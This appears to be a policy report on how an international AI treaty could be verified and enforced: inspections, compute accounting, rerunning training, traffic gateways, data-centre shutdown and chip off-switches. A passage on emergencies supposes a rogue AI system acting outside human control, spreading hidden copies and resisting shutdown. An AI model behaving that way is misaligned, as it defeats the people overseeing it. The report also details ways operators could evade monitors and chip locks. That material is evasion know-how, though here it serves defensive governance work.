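Under Article VII of the MIRI draft agreement, the Coalition Technical Body would choose the methods for continuous on-site verification. The article lists inspectors, tamper-proof cameras, measurements of power, heat and network traffic, monitoring built into chips, operators' declarations of their work, and reruns of that work. Scher and colleagues see supervised use as a reason for states to join, because members could keep running existing AI services and would have to power off only chips that inspectors could not verify.

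According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), inspectors have to confirm both that the operator did the work it declared and that its chips did nothing else. An operator could accurately account for 80 percent of its chips' time and use the rest for a secret training run.

### People and cameras on site

Besides counting chips, inspectors in a data centre can trace cables, seal equipment and leave cameras recording while they are away. None of this requires new chips or other new technology. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons, already has more than 1,400 surveillance cameras, 400 other sensors and 23,000 seals in place. Scher and colleagues also note that the US nuclear regulator stations two resident inspectors at each American commercial nuclear plant.

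Inspectors cannot tell what chips are computing by looking at a rack. Inspectors and cameras are mostly useful for protecting other monitoring methods, by making sure that nobody bypasses a power meter, swaps a chip or runs an extra cable out of the building.

The people who work in the data centre may know more. Baker and colleagues propose letting employees confidentially read some of their employer's declarations, so that an engineer who had worked on a secret run might notice it was missing. Employees would also meet inspectors regularly in person, which would make it harder for a government to silence them. Baker and colleagues think such a programme could start with little preparation, but they are unsure how well it would work, because that depends on how many accomplices a violation needs and how loyal they are.

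### Telling training from inference

Training and inference use the same chips and much of the same arithmetic. The clearest physical difference is in how the chips communicate. During training, chips working on one model repeatedly combine their proposed changes to the weights, called gradients, which moves huge amounts of data between them. During inference, a small group of chips can run a copy of the model and send out only text.

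Power use is a weaker clue. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes classifiers that identified AI training with 95 percent accuracy across ten types of model, using measurements such as power consumption, network traffic and how busy the chips were. That result comes from cooperative settings, and nobody has systematically tested the classifiers against an operator that disguises its work. Power readings alone cannot separate AI training from climate simulation or financial modelling, and Ansari notes that no published study gives their rate of false alarms. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, also expect classification to be difficult against a well-resourced state. It would be easier if operators gave inspectors temporary access to their code, because inspectors could then record what known workloads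 look like.

Another approach is to make forbidden work impractical, so that inspectors don't have to recognise it. Scher and Thiergart suggest wiring chips into groups of, for example, 128. Links inside each group would be fast, while the link to the outside would be fast enough for text but too slow for gradients. This would need only minor changes to existing equipment, and inspectors wouldn't need access to code, though they would have to monitor the cabling. Article VII would allow such limits.

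Each group would still be a powerful computer. If the chips were H100s running at the efficiency Scher and colleagues assume, a group of 128 could reach the MIRI draft's post-training limit of 10²³ FLOP in nine days and its training limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in three months. Groups of this size would suit an agreement with much higher limits, but the MIRI draft would need smaller groups or additional checks.

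Reinforcement learning makes training even harder to distinguish from inference. In this kind of training, a model writes many answers to a problem, a program or another model scores them, and the developer's software adjusts the weights to make the better answers more likely. Writing the answers is inference, so the chips doing it can look much like chips serving customers. They could also be in a different building from the chips that adjust the weights, sending them only text. Even proof that an approved model wrote the text would not show what the operator planned to do with it.

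After adjusting a model's weights, the operator has to send them back to the chips that generate the answers. The weights take up about a terabyte, so they are far harder to send over a slow link than text, although the operator could send updates less often. Inspectors would probably do best to watch for that traffic and concentrate on the chips where the weights change.

### Rerunning a declared training run

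In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, Shavit (2023) proposed checking a training run by repeating small parts of it. This can work because the same starting weights, data and settings give almost the same result each time. Shavit adapted the idea from "proof of learning", an earlier technique for proving who had trained a model.

Suppose an operator with 100 H100s declares a training run of 5 × 10²² FLOP, which the MIRI draft allows with approval and monitoring. The run takes about six days, and verification goes as follows.

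1. Before training, the operator fixes the settings and the order of the training data, and computes a hash of them. A hash is a short string calculated from a file. Any change to the file changes the hash, but nobody can work backwards from the hash to the file. The chips log the hash, so the operator cannot later substitute another plan.
2. During training, the operator regularly saves a copy of all the weights, called a checkpoint. Each chip also pauses at random moments, saves the piece of the model in its memory and records a hash of that piece. Shavit assumes one such snapshot per chip every ten days on average, so this run would leave about 60.
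3. Afterwards, an inspector picks chips at random, checks their serial numbers, looks for tampering and collects the recorded hashes. The operator must provide a training record that explains each one.
4. The operator loads the real data, settings and checkpoints into a trusted cluster, a small set of computers that both sides trust and that has no connection to the outside. The cluster confirms that these files match the earlier hashes.
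5. The inspector chooses a few pairs of neighbouring checkpoints. For each pair, the cluster starts from the earlier checkpoint, repeats the training on the data declared for that stretch, and compares the result with the later checkpoint. Random variation in the hardware prevents an exact match, so the test allows a small difference.
6. If the results agree, the inspector uses the record to check the run's size, data and methods against the rules.

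If the operator had secretly continued to 10²⁴ FLOP, the snapshots from the extra months would contain weights that the declared run could not have produced.

Shavit calculates how many chips inspectors would need to examine for a 90 percent chance of catching a forbidden training run within a month of its end. For an operator with 100,000 H100s and a run the size of Google's PaLM (2.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP), they would need to examine about 3,000 chips a year. To catch a run of 10²⁵ FLOP anywhere in a world with 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, they would need to examine 232,000 a year. Shavit estimates that 232 inspectors could do this, fewer than the 280 the IAEA had in 2021. The number of inspectors needed is inversely proportional to the size of the run, so enforcing the MIRI draft's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP would take about 2,300 inspectors.

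The main unsolved problem is forgery. Researchers have already fooled the original proof-of-learning test, and an operator under inspection would have more resources than the forgers it was designed to catch. Baker and colleagues describe how an operator could join pieces of different runs into one record, or write "training" code that copies in weights from an earlier computation. To make this harder, inspectors could require random starting weights and a random order of data, and could test each checkpoint for signs of memorising the most recent training data. Researchers have tested these defences only in limited experiments.

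Reinforcement learning is also hard to check by rerunning, because the model generates its own training data during the run and the operator cannot commit to that data in advance. Baker and colleagues suggest checking how the operator generated the data instead. Reruns are therefore weakest for reinforcement learning, which is a form of post-training, and the MIRI draft restricts post-training at a lower compute threshold than training from scratch.

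Shavit's version also needs chips that can prove which firmware they are running, which many older chips cannot do. Baker and colleagues propose doing the monitoring with separate devices, which technicians could add to chips already in use.

### Accounting for the rest of the chips' time

Without snapshots from inside the chips, an operator could declare its permitted work honestly and leave out a secret run. Baker and colleagues would look for the missing time through "compute accounting", which compares the declared work with what the chips could have done. One version uses this formula:

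chip-hours accounted for = declared operations ÷ (peak operations per hour × utilisation)

Utilisation is the share of its peak speed that a chip achieves in practice. A cluster of 1,000 H100s running for 30 days provides 720,000 chip-hours. At 50 percent utilisation on 8-bit numbers, it would perform about 2.6 × 10²⁴ operations. If inspectors have verified declared work of 2 × 10²⁴ operations, that accounts for about 560,000 chip-hours at the same utilisation. In the remaining 160,000, the chips could have done a secret post-training run more than five times the MIRI draft's limit. But an honest operator whose chips averaged 39 percent utilisation would show the same totals, because the declared work would have taken all 720,000 chip-hours.

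Utilisation can range from below 1 percent to around 90 percent, depending on the hardware, the type of work and the quality of the code. Baker and colleagues would narrow the range by modelling how fast each declared job should run and checking whether its power use over time looks as expected. An operator might still pad its declarations with repeated jobs or calculations that its chips never performed. Baker and colleagues conclude that outside measurements are suitable where a small share of undeclared computing is tolerable.

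The sensors can be simple, and they work with chips that are already installed. Precise accounting might require a sensor for every chip, which would mean making and fitting millions of them. One per rack would be cheaper but less accurate.

Devices that record data moving between chips would give inspectors more evidence of how the chips are being used. The links between servers carry around 100 gigabytes per second, enough to fill a one-terabyte drive in ten seconds, so a recorder could keep only samples. Links between individual chips are roughly ten times faster and often proprietary, and monitoring them would require redesigned equipment. Nobody yet knows how to use such samples to prove that a cluster ran only its declared program.

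### Fingerprinting a cluster's traffic

Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, propose recording traffic only where it enters or leaves the data centre. Every connection would pass through a gateway, designed so that neither side has to trust a processor the other supplied. The gateway would work with existing chips because it is outside them. It overwrites the parts of each data packet where an operator could hide a message, using random numbers that neither side controls. It also releases packets on a fixed schedule, so that their timing carries no message. It then hashes the contents and sends only the hashes to the inspectors. An optical splitter gives the operator a copy of this signal to check that the inspectors receive nothing else.

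In an example from Cankaya and colleagues, a chatbot answers two questions with 120 and 70 tokens (words or parts of words), and the data centre sends each token in its own packet. If the gateway makes one hash for every 150 packets, the first hash covers the whole first answer and 30 tokens of the second. When an inspector challenges that hash, the operator sends both questions and their answers to a secure facility. The facility runs the declared model again, rebuilds the 150 packets and hashes them. A match is strong evidence that the declared model produced the output. With 3,200 random challenges, inspectors would have a 96 percent chance of catching an operator who had misreported one record in a thousand.

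The costs are estimates, because nobody has built the gateway. For a cluster of 100,000 GPUs producing 200 million tokens per second, inspectors would store up to 200 petabytes of hashes a year and the operator up to 1,260 petabytes of text. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that the operator's hard drives would cost about €22.5 million, less than 1 percent of the data centre's cost. Hashing packets in larger batches would greatly reduce the storage needed. They expect a small team could build a demonstration device in a few months. Their software simulation handled only 39 megabits per second, whereas a typical link at the edge of a data centre carries 100 gigabits per second. Other engineers have built similar packet-cleaning devices that run at that speed.

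The gateway is meant to trap the results of secret training inside the cluster. It does not detect the training itself, and at present it would not contain the results reliably. Rerunning a model can produce slightly different outputs, so inspectors have to tolerate small mismatches, and an operator can use that tolerance to hide data in ordinary answers. Cankaya and colleagues estimate the leak at 0.1 bits per token. In the worst case, an operator could smuggle 40 megabits per second out of a cluster of 200,000 GPUs, enough to extract a one-terabyte model in under three days.

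Making inference exactly repeatable would close most of this leak. The Chinese company DeepSeek has published software that makes inference repeatable for a large commercial model, apparently with little loss of speed. A treaty could require operators to use such software, but inspectors would still need compute accounting to detect chip time used by a secret run.

### Reports signed by the chips

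A record made inside a chip could be more precise than any outside measurement. Baker and colleagues describe certificates that a chip would sign with a secret key to confirm that particular code and data had produced a particular model. Developers have already released a limited version. Secure boot, which lets a chip start only with approved software, would stop the owner from removing the reporting function, and a count stored on the chip would reveal deleted certificates. Engineers could also design chips that block undeclared work, though these would enforce the rules as well as supply evidence.

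Many existing chips have some of these features, but Baker and colleagues doubt that they are secure enough. Intel reported that researchers found 55 vulnerabilities in its own and AMD's comparable technologies in 2024. Inspectors might also distrust the chip's maker, as China probably would distrust evidence from American chips. Engineers generally cannot repair hardware flaws after manufacture. Baker and colleagues estimate that replacing 4 million H100s would cost $120 billion, and the world now has about five times that many H100-equivalents.

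H100s already contain counters that track the operations the chips perform. Ansari considers these the weakest option against a determined cheat, because Nvidia designed them for debugging and firmware can access them. Ansari cites an estimate that secure on-chip mechanisms would take 18 months to four years to develop, and another four years to become widespread.

In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues conclude that states cannot yet verify rules on data-centre computing, but could after about five years of serious effort. They assume deliberately difficult conditions: developers can spread training over many sites, algorithms improve quickly, and the rules cover even military and intelligence work. One system they propose would combine simple, specialised verification devices in each data centre with a jointly verified data centre that analyses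 the evidence without exposing it.

A treaty that began before the technology was ready would have to give inspectors more access instead. Scher and Thiergart think physical inspections can often substitute for the technology, but foreign inspectors would see much more.

### Assurance against secrecy

*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026), an article in the security publication War on the Rocks, draws a comparison with the nuclear test-ban talks of 1963. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, proposed three on-site inspections a year, and the United States wanted seven. Neither number came from a scientific calculation. Seismologists could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, so inspections would provide assurance, but they would also create opportunities for spying. The treaty signed later that year did not ban underground tests, the kind that required intrusive inspection.

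Inspectors checking a training run might learn how quickly a state can mobilise its compute, where its bottlenecks are, which sites do national-security work and how a leading laboratory organises its research. Daley expects this to set off a cycle. A state that fears spying gives inspectors less information, and the resulting uncertainty lets domestic opponents of the agreement demand more intrusive checks, which increases the fear of spying. Better AI analysis tools may not help, because they would be better at finding secrets as well as violations.

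In Daley's example, states agree to declare large training runs but can still carry them out. The conflict would probably be sharper under a ban, since a state that stops training loses more if its rival cheats. But methods for training frontier models would lose some of their value if nobody were allowed to use them, while military and intelligence secrets would keep theirs.

Under Article VII, sensitive sites can accept more automated monitoring as a compromise that gives foreign inspectors less physical access. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that other states may consider this unfair. A government that wanted to cheat would also have an obvious reason to do so at one of these sites.

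Technical methods are meant to let inspectors check compliance without seeing the work. In Baker and colleagues' version of the trusted cluster, the inspectors supply and protect the computers, while the operator controls everything that leaves the room and can limit the output to a "pass" or "fail". The UK AI Security Institute has piloted confidential model evaluations with Anthropic and the software organisation OpenMined, using security features in existing chips. The pilot shows that private testing is possible between cooperative partners, but it would be much harder between rival states.

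Small design choices can still expose secrets. Cankaya and colleagues note that if a hash covers a single token in a predictable format, an inspector can hash all 200,000 or so possible tokens to find the match. They recommend putting at least ten tokens in each packet or hashing many packets together.

Daley also warns that repeated reports, even if each is harmless, could together reveal the pace of a laboratory's experiments, and that a rival could store them to analyse later with better AI. Daley wants designers to measure such leaks and the inspected state to be able to audit what inspectors collect and keep. Daley mentions recent work that reduced leakage in six limited verification tasks, but does not think it settles whether a whole inspection system could withstand a state.

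Even with cryptography, governments must also decide how much doubt to accept. In compute accounting, the choice comparable to three or seven inspections is how much chip time may go unexplained. At a site with 100,000 H100s, an unexplained share of 1 percent would allow a secret run of 10²⁴ FLOP every 12 days. At 0.1 percent, the same run would take about four months, but inspectors would have to examine the site's work in much more detail.

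## How would data centres be shut down, and how would others know?

When inspectors cannot tell what an operator's chips are doing, the MIRI draft agreement requires the operator to power them off. It also requires continued checks, by inspectors or other approved means, that the chips stay off. Under Article VII, the Coalition Technical Body decides whether its methods give enough assurance, and it does not have to show that anyone broke the rules. The operator has a strong reason to make its work easy to check, because its chips must be powered off if doubt remains.

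The draft also contains milder orders. If monitoring of an approved training run reveals worrying capabilities, the Technical Body can pause the run until it considers continuing safe. A state that discovers a run above the legal limit must halt and report it, and needs the Technical Body's approval to restart it. The operator could comply with either order just by stopping the software, but the chips would still have power, so inspectors would have to keep checking what they were being used for.

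### From one customer to a whole site

The narrowest method is for a cloud company, which rents out computing, to suspend one customer without affecting the others. Ansari notes that cloud companies already record which chips each customer uses and for how long, for billing. But a suspended customer can split its work among several other cloud companies, perhaps in different countries. The method also cannot stop a developer that trains models on its own chips.

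Technicians can instead disconnect a cluster's network. Cutting its links to the outside stops a model from serving users or acting on other computers, but a training run that already has its data in the building can continue. Cutting the links between servers breaks up a large run. Each server can still work alone, but a common type with eight H100s would need about four years to reach the MIRI draft's training limit of 10²⁴ FLOP. Disconnecting the servers from each other would therefore severely hinder training, but anyone with access to the cables could quickly reconnect them.

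Powering off particular servers fits Article VII best, because the other servers in the building can keep running. Scher and Thiergart list this as one of two forms of emergency shutdown. The other is cutting both main and backup power to a whole data centre, which they rate as highly feasible and say could be arranged in less than a year.

Koopmanschap and Barten assume that an operator can cut all of a facility's power from a single point, which may be optimistic for a site with several sources of electricity. According to *From Grid to Chip* (2026), a data centre may move part of its demand to local storage when the grid has a fault, so a grid company acting alone could not be sure of shutting the site down. Colossus 2, for example, has a dedicated gas power plant about 1.5 kilometres away. Whoever orders a shutdown there would need control of the plant as well as the grid connection.

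Shutting down quickly can also disturb the grid. A large site that suddenly disconnects can push up the grid's frequency and the local voltage, and one that reconnects quickly can pull both down. In a planned shutdown, the operator could avoid most of this by reducing demand in steps agreed with the grid company.

The most lasting method is removing or destroying the chips. Under the MIRI draft, destruction would need official oversight, an approved method and a certificate, and nobody could salvage or resell the parts without permission. A state leaving the agreement would have to give 12 months' notice and, in that time, either make its covered clusters permanently unusable or send them out of its territory to a controller approved by the Executive Council, the agreement's governing body.

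Scher and colleagues considered destroying all existing chips. A violator would then have to build a chip industry first, which would lengthen the breakout time (the time needed to reach a forbidden result). But they think monitoring is feasible, so they decided that this benefit did not clearly justify losing all the permitted uses.

The times in the table are rough estimates of how long each form of shutdown would take if the operator cooperates. Scher and Thiergart instead estimate how soon each form could become available.

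| Method | Who must act | Time to stop | Time to reverse | What else stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suspend a cloud customer | Cloud company | Minutes | Minutes | The customer's lawful work |
| Disconnect a cluster's network | Site operator | Minutes to hours | Minutes to hours | Services that use the same links |
| Power off particular servers | Site operator | Minutes to hours | Hours | Other jobs on those servers |
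| Cut all power to a site | Site operator, and anyone who controls another supply | Minutes to hours | Hours to days | Everything in the building |
| Remove or destroy chips | Site operator, with inspectors present | Weeks or months at a large site | Weeks or months after removal; never after destruction | All lawful work on those chips |

The first four methods rely on people at the site or the cloud company obeying the order. The law would have to require them to obey, and if a government backed the operator's refusal, the shutdown would require coercion.

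### Confirming a shutdown from outside

Another state could check from outside whether a data centre has completely shut down. Scher and Thiergart suggest measuring how much power the site draws, finding out what generators it has, and possibly using thermal imaging. The power reading is the most direct evidence, since chips cannot compute without electricity. But a meter on the grid connection misses any electricity the site generates itself.

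Satellites can sometimes fill this gap. Gauld, Varon and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying AI data center nitrogen oxide (NOx) emissions from space*, used NASA's TEMPO instrument to measure pollution from the Colossus 2 gas plant. They first detected a plume in December 2025, and from March to mid-August 2026 the plant emitted an average of 870 kilograms of nitrogen oxides an hour. If the plant closed, the plume should disappear.

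This method would confirm a shutdown slowly and incompletely. Changes in the wind can throw off a single observation by more than 50 percent, so Gauld and colleagues average their data over two weeks, whereas a large cluster could finish a banned training run within hours. Even the two-week figures have a random error of about 213 kilograms an hour, roughly what 230 megawatts (MW) of the plant's unfiltered turbines emit. Those turbines could power more than 200,000 H100s, and their emissions could fall within the error. With the filters that its permit requires, the whole plant should emit only about 47 kilograms an hour, so the method could not distinguish full operation from closure.

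Heat is more general evidence, because chips turn almost all their electricity into heat, whatever the power source. The Landsat-8 satellite takes thermal images with a resolution of 100 metres, and clouds often block its view. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) describes a newer commercial satellite, HotSat-2, that can take thermal images by day and night with a resolution of 3.5 metres. That should be sharp enough to pick out a building's cooling equipment on land, but according to the paper it probably would not detect data centres under the sea. A warm cooling tower would also not show which computers in the building were running.

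### Why inspectors still need to go inside

Suppose a data centre normally uses 100 MW and its government announces that all the AI chips are off. The operator asks to keep 2 MW for lighting, security and maintenance, which seems reasonable for a building of that size. A foreign observer sees demand fall by 98 percent.

Scher and Thiergart equate 1 MW with roughly 1,000 H100s, so the remaining 2 MW could power about 2,000 of them:

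2 MW × 1,000 H100-equivalents per MW = 2,000 H100-equivalents

At the efficiency that Scher and colleagues assume, 2,000 H100s would reach the MIRI draft's post-training limit of 10²³ FLOP in about 14 hours and its training limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in just under six days. The number of chips that 2 MW can power depends on the equipment. Scher and Thiergart estimate that 100,000 H100s need about 130 MW, so 2 MW would power only about 1,500. With hardware as efficient as Colossus 2's, 2 MW could power more than 2,300 H100-equivalents.

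A better meter would not solve the problem, because an observer still would not know what the electricity was being used for. To rule out a cluster of 16 H100s, the largest the draft allows outside a declared facility, the observer would have to account for all but about 16 kilowatts of the site's power use, less than one five-thousandth of its normal demand. Outside readings can confirm that most of a large data centre has stopped, which would be enough to rule out the largest training runs, but they cannot confirm that every chip is off.

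Inspectors inside a data centre can easily check whether it is shut down. They can see whether servers have power, watch them with cameras and look for extra cables or generators. Scher and Thiergart point out that AI chips need racks, cooling and network equipment to work, so an operator could prove that its chips were idle by stacking them on a table in view of an inspectors' camera. Reinstalling thousands of chips would take much longer than turning the power back on, so other states would have time to notice on camera.

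This kind of inspection also reveals much less than workload verification, because inspectors do not need to know anything about the operator's models or code. That might be an advantage for a military data centre, but only if its owner could do without the chips.

### Planned halts and emergencies

In a planned halt, the authorities know which chips must stop and can give notice. The operator can save its work and move other services elsewhere, and inspectors can arrive before the power goes off. Barnett and colleagues devote most of their July 2025 paper to planned halts and cover emergency shutdown in an appendix. Their examples of an emergency are an AI system acting on its own outside anyone's control, and one that a malicious user is using for a large cyberattack.

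The authorities may not know where such a system is running, but they might trace it through its internet address. If it is confined to a few data centres, Barnett and colleagues think shutting it down is fairly straightforward. If copies have spread to personal computers, finding them all could be effectively impossible. For that case, the appendix suggests researching measures such as shutting down parts of the electricity grid or disabling electronics over a wide area with an electromagnetic pulse, though nobody knows whether these would work.

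The appendix also covers ways to limit damage before a shutdown succeeds. Cloud companies, financial services and online job platforms could check that their customers are real people, to stop a rogue system from renting chips or earning money. Stock markets, power grids and supply chains could have circuit breakers that prevent one failure from causing others.

How soon power should return also depends on the type of emergency. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, separates accidents, such as many AI systems interacting too fast for people to oversee, from cases where an AI system works against human control. For accidents, Gruetzemacher recommends automatic circuit breakers that reset quickly, like those that pause stock trading. Against a hostile system, authorities should escalate in deliberate steps and keep each restriction until they have removed the threat,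 because hidden copies of the system could otherwise start up again.

The argument about hostile systems also applies to a government that cheats on a treaty. If the government could restore power as soon as inspectors left, it could resume its training run from the last saved copy of the weights. The MIRI draft's requirement to keep confirming that chips are off is therefore as important as the order to turn them off.

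Barnett and colleagues suggest that governments may not take a halt seriously until an emergency has happened. One of their plans, "Last-minute Wake-up", begins with an emergency response and then moves to worldwide monitoring of compute. In that case, officials would need shutdown methods before any treaty had created inspectors or a register of chips. Many owners would be unprepared too. The software company Kiteworks surveyed 459 security and compliance professionals and found that 79 percent had no tested way to shut down an active AI agent in real time, according to ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’*.

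### Harm to other services

Cutting the power to a data centre stops everything in it. If a hospital keeps patient records there or a bank processes payments there, those systems also fail unless a copy is running elsewhere. Scher and Thiergart warn of this harm and recommend keeping AI chips apart from other important computers, so that an operator can shut down one without the other.

Under Article V of the MIRI draft, states would likewise "aim to avoid" housing AI chips with other computers, except those that support the AI chips. Scher and colleagues give a different reason, which is that mixed sites make it harder to verify what the chips are doing. They do not consider separation strictly necessary, because mixed sites are common and dividing them might be more trouble than monitoring them.

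That seems to undervalue keeping AI chips and ordinary servers in separate buildings. A government would hesitate to cut power to a building that a hospital depended on, and an operator planning to cheat could mix the two on purpose. Separation would also make power readings easier to interpret, because ordinary servers would no longer account for an unknown part of the demand. For existing mixed sites, the practical alternative is to put AI chips on their own electrical circuits, which staff could switch off separately.

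Separate buildings would not protect services that depend on AI models themselves. Gary Barlet of the security company Illumio told ITPro that the sudden loss of a model could disrupt a business's work overnight, and advised companies to avoid relying on one provider. That would help if a government switched off a single company's model, but much less if a halt covered several providers' data centres at once. A hospital or bank would then need older software or staff who could do the work by hand.

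*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) recommends that a shutdown plan specify what to stop, who can authorise the shutdown, and which functions must continue through independent alternatives. Gruetzemacher adds that such preparation makes a shutdown more credible, since leaders are more likely to order one if they expect the harm to be manageable. In a planned halt, operators could move essential AI services to chips that inspectors had already verified. There might be no time for that in an emergency, so the spare capacity would have to exist beforehand.

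## Can chips be built to stop working without permission?

Switching off a data centre from inside works only if somebody on the site is willing to do it. Several engineers have therefore proposed building the control into the AI chip. The chip would stop computing unless it held a valid usage licence, a cryptographically signed permission from whoever the agreement put in charge. If a government expelled the inspectors, its chips would stop working once their licences expired, whether or not the operators cooperated. Some designs are detailed, but Ansari found no working prototype of a governance off-switch as of April 2026.

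### Why permission has to expire

*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes a "deadman's switch" that stops a chip when its licence runs out. The name comes from devices like the pedal that a train driver must keep pressed for the train to keep moving. A smuggled chip in a shielded basement would stop working because nobody would be sending it new licences. Petrie argues that no one can reliably send an "off" signal to a hidden chip, since a violator could disconnect it from the internet and shield it from radio signals.

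The drawback is that any interruption to the supply of licences, such as a cut cable or an attack on the licensing service, would eventually halt lawful work too. Petrie suggests licences that last for days, which would give operators time to restore the connection or get licences another way, such as by satellite or on a storage device.

Licences that last for days may be too long for a large cluster, because each chip could keep running until it had used up its allowance, even after the authoriser stopped issuing licences. At the efficiency that Scher and colleagues assume, 100,000 H100s with one day's allowance left could still perform about 8.5 × 10²⁴ operations, more than eight times the MIRI draft's ceiling for a training run. Expiring licences are therefore suitable for a planned halt, or for when a government slowly stops cooperating, but in an emergency someone would still have to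 cut the power.

### How an embedded off-switch works

Petrie would spread thousands of small circuits, called security blocks, across each chip. Every block controls a simple operation the chip needs, such as adding numbers or sending data left or right. Each block independently follows the same procedure.

1. When the chip powers on, the block has a usage allowance of zero and prevents the operation it controls.
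2. The block generates a random number, 128 bits long, and sends it to the authoriser, probably through the chip's owner.
3. If the authoriser approves, it uses a secret key to sign a usage licence that is valid only for that number.
4. The block checks the signature with a matching public key, which the manufacturer has wired permanently into the circuit. The public key can confirm a signature but cannot create one.
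5. If the signature is valid, the block adds a specified amount to its allowance.
6. The block subtracts one from the allowance for each operation it permits. At zero, it prevents the operation again until a new licence arrives.

The random number stops owners from reusing old licences. A block generates a new number for each licence, so an old licence would work only if the same number came up again. Petrie puts the chance of matching an earlier licence at about 10⁻²⁵, assuming that authorisers have already issued 36 × 10¹² of them. That total appears to be ten times too high, because the stated inputs of 1,000 blocks per chip, a million chips and two licences a day for five years give 3.65 × 10¹². The larger total would be right for 10,000 blocks per chip, a number the paper uses elsewhere, but the chance is negligible with either total.

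The allowance also disappears when the chip loses power, so an owner cannot save it by switching the chip off. But because the allowance counts operations rather than hours, an owner could apparently leave a chip powered on and idle for months and then use what remains. The authoriser would therefore have to keep each allowance small.

### Why use thousands of blocks

If one circuit controls the whole chip, an attacker needs to bypass only that circuit. If the chip has thousands of these circuits, the attacker has to bypass most or all of them without damaging the working parts beside them. An attacker who could safely bypass a single circuit 999 times out of 1,000 would have about a 1 in 22,000 chance of safely bypassing 10,000 in a row.

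This example assumes that each attempt succeeds or fails independently. If all the blocks shared a design mistake, one attack might defeat them all. Petrie therefore recommends mixing several kinds of block in each chip, some using different cryptographic methods and some using none. A block without cryptography would store 10,000 secret bits that the authoriser also knows, and each licence would have to contain 50 of those bits that the block had picked at random. After five years of roughly monthly licences, an eavesdropper might know half the secret. Petrie estimates that even then, forging a licence by guesswork would take about a year, because the block would be designed to respond slowly.

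The blocks would take up little space. The circuit that checks signatures needs about 9,000 logic gates with four transistors each, and Petrie rounds the size of a block up to 40,000 transistors. An H100 has 80 billion, so:

10,000 blocks × 40,000 transistors ÷ 80 billion transistors = 0.5 percent of the chip

Ansari thinks Petrie's figure of 40,000 transistors per block leaves little room for the extra circuitry that smartcards and payment terminals need to keep attackers from disturbing a calculation or learning secrets from the chip's power use. But even if each block needed five times as many transistors, 10,000 blocks would occupy only 2.5 percent of an H100. The manufacturer could instead fit 2,000 of the larger blocks into the original 0.5 percent. The extra circuitry seems to affect the price more than whether the design can work.

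Reliability may be a bigger problem, since any block can disrupt the chip. If each had a one-in-a-million chance of a defect, about 1 percent of chips with 10,000 blocks would contain at least one faulty block. Petrie expects chipmakers to manage this risk as they already do for the many other components on a chip, but acknowledges that the blocks could complicate the chip's physical design.

### Attacks on chip locks

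Owners physically possess their chips, so a lock has to withstand more than hacking over the internet. Petrie considers the following kinds of attack.

| Kind of attack | Main proposed defences |
|---|---|
| Reusing an old licence | A new random number for each licence |
| Routing work through parts of the chip that no block controls | Audits of the chip's layout before manufacture |
| Disturbing the chip so that it skips a check | Many separate blocks, randomly timed checks and fault detectors |
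| Physically altering the circuits | Placing the lock's transistors beside ones the chip needs |
| Reading secret keys from the chip | Public-key blocks, which store no secret |
| Adding a backdoor during design or manufacture | Audits of the design, and taking apart a sample of finished chips |
| Breaking the cryptography, perhaps with a quantum computer | Several different algorithms, and some blocks that use none |

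How well these defences work depends on the attacker. Ansari expects companies trying to evade the rules to look mostly for software flaws, which existing security methods can handle in principle. A well-funded criminal group could attack selected chips with commercially available equipment. A state could alter circuits in specialised laboratories, but Ansari considers it economically implausible to do this to thousands of chips one at a time. A backdoor inserted at the factory would be more serious because it would affect the whole production run.

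The MIRI draft's limits are so low that a state could break them without thousands of chips. Petrie aims to prevent the unauthorised use of 10,000 or more, but 100 unlocked H100s could reach the banned 10²⁴ FLOP in about four months. A lock that made each chip expensive to crack would be much more useful under an agreement with a ceiling of 10²⁷ FLOP.

Ansari argues that locks do not have to be unbreakable, provided that an attack by a state leaves evidence that inspectors can find later. The IAEA's seals work on this principle. Evidence is enough to deter a government that wants to keep its cheating secret, but one that has decided to break the agreement openly can remove the lock. The chip would then keep working unless tampering with the lock permanently disabled it.

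### Firmware licences for existing chips

Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, had earlier described a simpler lock that manufacturers might add to existing chips through a firmware update. Each licence would specify one chip, a unique licence number and a permitted number of clock cycles, the ticks that pace a chip's work. The example licence allows 10¹⁵ cycles, or about six days at 2 billion cycles a second. The chip would record the licence as used, count down the cycles and halt at zero unless it had another licence.

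Nvidia's public documentation suggests that the H100 already has the most important security features for this, including secure boot (the startup check for approved firmware) and the ability to refuse older firmware. But the chip also needs a permanent record of used licences that its owner cannot erase, and Petrie guesses that its secure memory may have only tens or hundreds of bits to spare. The authoriser might therefore have to issue fewer, longer-lasting licences, which would slow a halt.

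The bigger weakness is that the lock depends on a few security features that are not spread across the chip. An attacker who got unauthorised firmware past the startup check could remove the licensing system. A signed firmware release with a flaw could also remain usable indefinitely on chips that had not been updated to reject it. Petrie expects physical attacks to need expensive equipment and to be hard to repeat reliably on thousands of chips.

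In April 2024, Petrie estimated that developers could build a proof of concept in three months and a sturdier version in six, and that manufacturers could deploy it within a year. These were rough guesses because the details of the chips' designs are not public, and Petrie assumed that a manufacturer would want to do it.

In August 2025, Nvidia said in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* that its GPUs "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors". It argued that such a control would be a single point of failure that hackers could exploit. It compared the idea to the Clipper Chip of 1993, an American encryption chip with built-in government access, in which researchers found fundamental flaws.

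This argument is strongest against a secret switch that one government or company controls. Petrie's 2025 design would let outsiders audit the lock, and its many blocks would leave no single circuit for an attacker to target. The signing keys would still be a danger, so it would matter a great deal who held them. A thief could use them to authorise any chip that accepted them, and destroying every copy would permanently disable the chips.

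### Rules finer than on or off

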